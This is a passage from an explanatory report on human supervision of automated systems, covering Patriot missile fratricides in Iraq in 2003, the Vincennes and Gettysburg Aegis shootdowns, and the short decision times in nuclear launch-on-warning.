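- **A common authority.** US share exchanges follow the same rule under one regulator, so sellers cannot escape a halt by moving to another exchange. Nobody has that authority over sterling. Responsibility for US government bonds and their futures is divided among several agencies.
- **A defined measure of trouble.** Traders know exactly what a 7% fall in the S&P 500 means, and nobody has to argue about it during a crash. But a falling price can also mean that the market is working, so Chen would have regulators look for direct signs of disorder as well. The measure itself can also fail. In 2021 the S&P 500 calculation still had no fully independent backup, although its owner planned to arrange one.
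- **A clock that can be stopped for everyone.** Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, even if they dislike the risk. The stop has to include the related markets that they use to value or hedge it. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, from a trading firm, points out that the coordinated US rules do not apply outside regular hours. On three of the four mornings in March 2020, the future had already hit its limit overnight.
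- **Losses that can be reversed.** US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the four halts of March 2020. With sterling, the two sides to each trade generally had to agree between themselves whether to cancel it or change the price.

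## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defence units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Unlike bad trades, which exchanges can cancel, these shootdowns could not be reversed. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. Soldiers call such attacks on their own or allied forces fratricide.

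### How a battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at radar screens. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, an MIT course presentation (Bertuccelli, 2004), one soldier, an officer, identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while the other, an assistant, helps assess each target and fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

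An engagement has five steps:

1. The radar detects an object and follows its path, or track.
2. The computer classifies the track as an aircraft or a type of missile, and displays the matching symbol.
3. The battery sends out a coded radio query. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers it, called identification friend or foe (IFF). An enemy missile gives no answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed.
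4. The crew considers any other information it has, such as reports from headquarters, and applies its rules on when it may fire.
5. A launcher fires an interceptor, which the crew can still abort in flight.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises it (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

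In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, criticises its automatic mode for being almost all-or-nothing. Crews have few points at which they can influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

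### Why ballistic missiles led to automation

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, mainly to defend against aircraft, it told units not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 onwards allowed the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which fall towards their targets at several times the speed of sound. Bertuccelli gives rough times for such an engagement:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
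| Whole flight of an Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Detecting the launch | 20 seconds |
| Checking where the missile will land and confirming its identity | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Choosing a launcher and sending data to the interceptor | 20 seconds |

The crew cannot spend the incoming missile's whole flight deciding, because the interceptor needs time to reach it and should hit it well above the ground. Suppose 90 seconds are available, and detection takes 20, launch preparation 20 and the interceptor's flight 40. That leaves 10 seconds for judgment, so a crew that needs 60 seconds to confirm the target would fire 50 seconds too late. If three missiles arrive together, the same two soldiers have to judge all three in those 10 seconds.

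Crews first used automatic mode against ballistic missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. Soldiers reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down. In Hawley's account, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war and began to rely too much on automatic mode. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot's assigned task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, although crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

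### The Tornado on 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the battery fired a missile that killed both men on board.

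The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several faults together caused the error. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, so it was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. A definition based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

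The Tornado and the Patriot battery also both had problems with identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. They thought its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used.

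The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it knew little about what else was flying nearby. The inquiry thought that better information would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) put the time at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting weapons to their users. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to soldiers who believed that a missile was aimed at them.

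The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, whereas Bertuccelli says both of the 2003 shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. Either way, the crew followed its rules for self-defence. It had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### An F-16 pilot fires first

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Some accounts date the incident to 25 March, but US Central Command, which ran the war, placed it on 24 March.

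The pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot's decision in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Other allied pilots had to manoeuvre sharply and call radar aircraft for help when a Patriot locked on to them, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. Like the Patriot crews, these pilots had to respond to an apparent threat before they could identify it.

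StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch. The page gives no source, so this is weak evidence.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, some units put their launchers on standby but kept the computer in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

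On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and headquarters marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery detected a missile and concluded that it was under attack. Their agreement made the batteries and headquarters more confident.

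According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report based partly on unnamed Army sources, the second battery's display showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq that would land on the battery's own position. The crew could have pressed a button to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. One of them killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the second F/A-18.

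The officer directing the battalion's engagements had given the order: "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. In his account, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire without anyone having decided to shoot. According to The Washington Post's summary of the official findings, headquarters instead ordered the launch of two missiles, but Riggs, like Hawley, describes an order to ready the launchers.

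It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command said that operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile, but did not explain how in its summary. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. He says there was no missile, and that the interceptor's seeker happened to find White's aircraft when it searched for one. If he is right, working IFF equipment might not have saved White, because no aircraft would have been at the position the battery was querying. According to Riggs, the displays labelled the other F/A-18 "unknown", which suggests that IFF had not identified that aircraft as friendly either.

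About 100 miles to the south, officers at another battery saw the surviving F/A-18's label change from "unknown" to ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were further away and had more time, and they held fire while they checked the flight data. The next day, the display at the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with headquarters. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system.

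Riggs's account, which draws on unnamed sources, is hard to verify because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. If it is accurate, people could prevent a mistaken launch when they had time to check or a reason to doubt the display.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and based on hindsight. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted.

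### Warnings and "undisciplined automation"

Soldiers had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Riggs was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

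In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. The team reviewed about 20 years of human-performance assessments and test reports in the Army's files. A series of tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it. Officials often dismissed poor crew performance as something training could fix later, but then did not fix it.

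However, the reports did not contain 20 years of clear warnings. Hawley faults specialists in his own field for failing to recognise how serious the problems were. His clearest evidence of an early warning is a paper he wrote in 1992, an unpublished first version of *The Human Side of Automation*. After the war, a member of the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. Hawley himself says only that specialists can predict the kinds of errors automation will cause, but not when or how often they will happen.

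He calls the underlying problem "undisciplined automation". Designers automated functions, and the Army used them, without enough regard for the effect on people. The crew had to handle whatever the computer could not, but nobody had worked out what those tasks were, whether soldiers could do them or how to train soldiers for them. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

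A crew's supervision matters only if the crew sometimes overrules the computer. To stop a mistaken launch, an operator must notice that something is wrong, know which information would settle it, and find that information in time. An operator trained only to follow the computer's recommendations will approve the wrong ones along with the right ones. Hawley therefore argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

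*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a decision to fire, or not to fire, that results from conscious problem-solving, so having someone at the controls is not enough. Semi-automatic mode does not guarantee such control, and better training cannot give operators more time to decide. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system at all.

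### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. The percentage is high partly because Iraq fired few missiles at the areas Patriot defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine such missiles and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

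Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been only 0.2% of its engagements. These rates are crude, because some aircraft flew past several batteries and others never came near one. But they show why a system designed for heavy missile attacks could be dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training that taught crews to trust it, a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

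The Board found two other weaknesses, neither specific to Patriot. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that the military had never properly fixed it. Air defence systems also shared too little information, which could leave a battery almost alone on the battlefield. The Board recommended more operator control, better IFF and protected routes for returning aircraft.

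Speed only partly explains the two shootdowns. Patriot was built to stop missiles that arrive so fast that crews have little time to decide. But neither aircraft was a threat, and several of the faults existed before either appeared on a screen. Officials could have loaded the missing codes, narrowed the definition of an anti-radiation missile and told crews about false tracks without slowing any launch.

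### What changed and what lasted

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile. The units did not fire again during the invasion, and the rule was not tested because no more ballistic missiles arrived.

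Hawley described some of the later reforms in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). *Patriot Wars* gives his assessment six years later.

| Area | What the Army changed | What Hawley found later |
|---|---|---|
| Control of launches | Added "Weapon Safe", a setting that requires an operator's consent to engage | A step back from full automation that avoided the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby |
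| Command | Added more oversight of decisions to fire | The Air Force still held authority over every shot in 2017 |
| Attitude to the computer | Accepted that it can be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications | Perhaps the most important change |
| Training | Added scenarios like those of 2003 | Not substantially longer, and mostly additions to old courses |
| Experience | Left routine job rotation in place | Crews still moved on before they became fully proficient |

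In 2006, in an early test of the reforms, the Army tried out new software and a larger battalion command post, similar in concept to the one on a Navy Aegis cruiser. Hawley's team found that engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Even so, the request to release the software included little about these problems.

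In the 2011 article, Hawley quoted the Pentagon's director of testing, who said Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017, tests of software upgrades were still producing incidents like those of 2003, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised. The Army had found it easier to add a setting and buy training equipment than to keep soldiers in the same job for several years.

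In response to the British inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command also recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning that would cover every way the IFF equipment could fail. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out both recommendations.

### Why armies still need the automation

Hawley would keep automatic operation because, he argues, people who approve each launch may be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He also argues that a crew that trusts the system too little can be as dangerous as one that trusts it too much. The 2003 record gives this view some support. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

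*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports objections from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group. She pointed out that Iraq's ballistic missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds it had fired in 1991, and that Patriot had failed against low-flying cruise missiles. The Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range still made them fairly difficult targets.

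Interception figures also need independent checking. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a long dispute between the Army and two MIT scientists over how many Scuds Patriot stopped in 1991. Bertuccelli quotes one of the critics, Theodore Postol, as saying the interception rate was possibly 0%.

More recent attacks have been much larger. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night, including more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to the Israeli military. The military said that Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of them. This figure is self-reported, and it combines ballistic missiles with slow drones that took hours to arrive. If about three of 320 weapons got through and all three were ballistic missiles, the interception rate for ballistic missiles would be about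 97.5%. The figure also does not show how many interceptor launches a person approved, so it is better evidence for missile defence in general than for automatic firing.

One compromise is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, which leave people the least time to decide, and to require human consent for everything else. This protects an aircraft only if the computer does not mistake it for a missile, and Patriot batteries were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles on the night White died.

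## Two Aegis cruisers: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

The US Navy defends its ships with Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles. Like Patriot, Aegis can fire by itself, but the Navy prefers to have people decide. Twice, the captain of an Aegis cruiser decided to fire at an aircraft that was no threat. In July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people on board died. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, whose crew of two ejected, and narrowly missed another. Both ships had a human in the loop, so the two cases test how much protection that gives.

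### What Aegis does and what it leaves to people

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), describes the range of Aegis settings alongside Patriot's. The Navy calls the automatic Aegis settings "doctrines", rules that the crew switches on.

| Aegis setting | What the system does | What people do | Patriot equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
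| Manual identification | Detects and follows a track | Label the track and decide whether to fire | Manual identification |
| Identification doctrines | Send IFF queries, label tracks and remove false ones | Decide whether to fire | Automatic identification |
| Auto SM | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | Launch the missile by hand | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet preset conditions | Can stop an engagement | Automatic engagement |

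Aegis measured where an aircraft was and how it was moving, and people had to work out what it was. A label such as "hostile" therefore does not mean that the radar has recognised a particular aircraft. The main source on the Vincennes is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. In his comments on the findings, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft.

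Crowe also pointed out that a long-range radar normally gives a crew more time to decide. An aircraft flying towards a ship at 380 knots takes almost 24 minutes to cover 150 nautical miles. But Vincennes was so close to an Iranian airfield that its radar first detected the airliner at 47 miles, just after take-off.

### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked one of these warships, USS Stark, by mistake. The Navy had since made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of a possible Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

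On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

| Local time | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | An operator reports an F-14 |
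| 10:21 | 28 | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | In about the next minute, crew members report a descent and the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 | The ship launches two missiles, which hit the aircraft 8 miles away |

The time from detection to impact was 7 minutes and 8 seconds. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was approaching ten miles.

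Rogers spent most of those minutes on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's two main guns jammed with a round in it. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew follows and directs a battle.

Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until 10, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. At the airliner's speed, this gave the crew about 95 more seconds. The airliner climbed almost 3,000 feet in that time, and the consoles showed the climb. The extra time could have prevented the shootdown, but Rogers' main adviser on air defence did not check the altitude on his own screen.

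### How the airliner became an F-14

No one answered the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

The F-14 report came from a mistake with IFF:

1. As the airliner took off, an operator selected it on his screen and used a separate control unit to query it.
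2. This unit accepted replies only from a chosen area, which did not move with the aircraft. The operator had to move it by hand.
3. He left it in place for almost 90 seconds, so the unit was still listening to Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown away.
4. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.
5. The reply was a military code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, so he reported an F-14.

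The main Aegis computer recorded only a civilian code from the airliner throughout the flight. That did not prove the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can send the same type of code. The operator had looked at an airline timetable, but the flight was late.

One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 report.

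### A climb reported as a dive

The investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported or remembered.

| Distance in nautical miles | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Crew members' reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft, the highest it reached |
| 20 | 10,000 ft | Already descending |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 12 | 12,370 ft | It had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 ft |
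| 10 (launch) | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

Some of these memories probably formed after the event. The investigators traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, when it was falling into the sea. But a sailor who coordinated tracks testified that he had reported a descent before the launch, and three others supported him. It is not clear whether the three reached that view independently.

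A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested an explanation called "scenario fulfillment". Once the sailor believed an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he took it on himself to keep warning of the danger over the ship's internal circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The theory accounts for his behaviour, but it is hard to check after the event, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed.

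Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the sailor might have misread his screen, or called out only the distance, which others took for the altitude. A count of "eleven, ten, nine" could mean miles or thousands of feet. Either way, the adviser beside Rogers accepted the reports and passed them on. He told investigators that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable instead of to the data.

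The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. But all three judged Rogers's decision reasonable, given what he had heard and how little time he had.

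The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of the crew thought it was a civilian flight, and the captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because of its path and the absence of radar signals from it. The captain had an easier decision, since no gunboats were attacking Sides and the airliner was not flying towards the ship. Still, the crew saw that the airliner was climbing, so it was possible to identify it correctly within those seven minutes.

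Crowe had initially told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Vincennes crew had reported a descent to their superiors, and without the tapes that account might never have been corrected.

Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the captain's large screens, making the IFF query area follow the selected aircraft, and training crews with simulated airliners among the attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to change the displays and to test operators psychologically. Crist issued a letter of censure to Rogers' adviser for not checking the reports, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, the Secretary of Defense agreed, and nobody faced discipline.

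The investigation was limited because the American military was judging its own crew, and because the investigators lacked the best evidence from the aircraft, which Iran held. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, but the investigation did not include a response from Iran.

### Gettysburg fires on two returning fighters

USS Gettysburg was the air defence command ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December 2024 the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who fired back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. Late that evening GMT (early on 22 December local time), Gettysburg's crew misidentified two returning F/A-18s as cruise missiles.

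The Navy released its partly redacted, 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first crew thought the ship was aiming at a drone until the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew turned on their afterburners and watched the other missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

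Gettysburg had two electronic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, IFF and Link 16, and both had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 is a data network over which each aircraft automatically sends its identity and position, as Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening.

The sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was faulty, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They therefore had no reason to discount a missing reply. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and had labelled the two fighters "unknown".

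Other sources of information were weaker than usual too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Staff had also reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against the Houthi attack, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object.

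### The calls to stop

At 11:25 a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed signs that a supposed cruise missile was a friendly aircraft. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease or hold fire. The War Zone adds that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire.

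The five-minute delay made no difference to the first aircraft. To save the second from attack, someone would have had to recognise the error and get an order through within about a minute. The investigators thought this was possible. They found that the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

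The investigators also rejected lack of time as an excuse for the incident as a whole, concluding that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent it. Shortly after the shootdown, Fortune (2024) had noted that earlier Houthi attacks left sailors just seconds to decide. The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent".

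That is much harsher than the Navy's treatment of Rogers, although both captains were relying on false reports during a real attack. One difference is that Fogarty and his reviewers mostly judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, whereas the later investigators judged Gettysburg's captain by everything available to him. They also concluded that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand. Even so, they wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown, and that his crew had failed to help him when he lost track of the situation.

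Much of what went wrong began before that night. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. One official on the group's staff complained that a joint exercise had lasted just two days, with no chance to repeat anything that failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with the failure of sailors on the cruiser to speak up forcefully. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, admitted that he had not properly assessed the combined risk of faulty equipment and poorly prepared crews.

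Engineers found Gettysburg's IFF fault on other ships across the surface fleet. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and it has started 15 training initiatives. It has not published results showing whether crews now make fewer such mistakes. The captain left his post in January 2025. The Navy says it held people accountable but has not named them or described any punishments.

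### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare the Vincennes with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to show that two organisations can use similar equipment very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is set to automatic. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

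The same manual told crews that if they ran out of time and a contact had not given the correct IFF reply, they must assume it was an enemy. This rule can protect a ship from a real missile, but it also means that a person may fire at a target that has already been classified by default. On Vincennes, an operator had labelled the airliner "assumed enemy" before it had flown ten miles, and the crew never accepted anything as proof that the label was wrong. Gettysburg's own equipment was failing, so the fighters could not easily prove to its crew that they were friendly.

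Aegis recorded a civilian code and a steady climb for Flight 655. Both pointed to an airliner, but the crew had to draw that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the system's role when they say that Aegis identified the flight as a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this. Their broader point, that a preference for human decisions did not remove the risk, is better supported, and the Gettysburg incident, a month after their study appeared, supports it further.

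None of this shows whether the Army's or the Navy's practice is safer. A fair comparison would require counting the friendly and civilian aircraft that flew within range of each system unharmed, and the real attacks each system stopped. Patriot crews in 2003 also faced ballistic missiles, while the two cruisers fired at much slower aircraft.

More automation might have helped Vincennes, where the data were accurate and people misreported them. Its crew needed a better way to see the data the computer already had. More automation would have been less likely to help Gettysburg, because an automatic setting that relied on the same faulty IFF could have fired at both fighters, and perhaps at the third as well. Gettysburg's crew needed to know which of the computer's inputs were unreliable.

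### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. A preliminary inquiry reportedly attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If so, a pilot firing manually shot down more friendly aircraft in one incident than Patriot batteries did during the entire 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A preliminary attribution does not establish why the pilot fired, what his instruments showed or whether anyone had told him about the American aircraft, so it is not evidence that a more automatic system would have done better. But if one pilot fired on all three, he probably kept his mistaken belief from one shot to the next, as Gettysburg's crew did when they fired on the second F/A-18.

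## Launch on warning: the nuclear decision in minutes

About seven minutes passed between USS Vincennes's first radar contact and the impact of its missiles. A US president warned of a Russian nuclear attack would have about as long to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroyed them. As far as public records show, nuclear states have left the launch decision to people but given them very little time to make it.

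### Four moments to fire

A state that fears a nuclear attack can plan to launch its own missiles at four different moments.

| Plan | When the missiles leave | What leaders know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Before the enemy fires | Intelligence suggests that an attack is coming |
| Launch on warning | After sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands | What satellites and radars show |
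| Launch under attack, in the strict sense | After the first nuclear explosions, while more warheads are on their way | The attack is real, but its extent is unclear |
| Riding out the attack | After the warheads have landed | What the attack destroyed and, probably, who carried it out |

Launch on warning requires early detection, a quick decision by the president and a rapid launch by the forces (Blair, *Loose Cannons*, 2020).

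"Launch under attack" has had two meanings. In 1960, planners at the US National Security Council doubted that missiles should be launched on a warning alone, and wanted sensors that would confirm explosions. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, calls this policy "launch under attack". According to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff later defined the term as a launch after warning of an attack and before the first impact. That is the same as launch on warning, so the "launch-under-attack option" in the US war plan did not require an explosion on American soil.

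The planners of 1960 were worried because a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back. Under a system that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, bombers could take off on a warning, circle at set points in the Arctic and wait for a second order to attack or come home.

### Seven minutes for the president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for the US land-based missile Minuteman and became a well-informed critic of launch on warning.

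| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under attack |
| 4 to 9 | Staff alert the president and bring advisers into a conference call |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while ground radars confirm the attack |
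| 17 to 20 | The president proves his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The last American missile has to launch by minute 27. Assessment and briefing take 10 minutes and carrying out the order takes another 10, which leaves 7 minutes for the decision.

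A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If every other step took as long as before, the procedure would be 5 minutes too slow. Even a president who decided as soon as the briefing ended could not launch the first missile until minute 15, when the warheads would be arriving.

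In a talk reported in the Abolition Forum's *Risks Arising from Peacetime Nuclear Operations*, Blair said that warning teams have three minutes to judge a threat and that the president's briefing may last only thirty seconds. If the president were already on the line, the briefing could end four and a half minutes after the launch. Carrying out the order would still take ten minutes, which would leave the president half a minute to decide.

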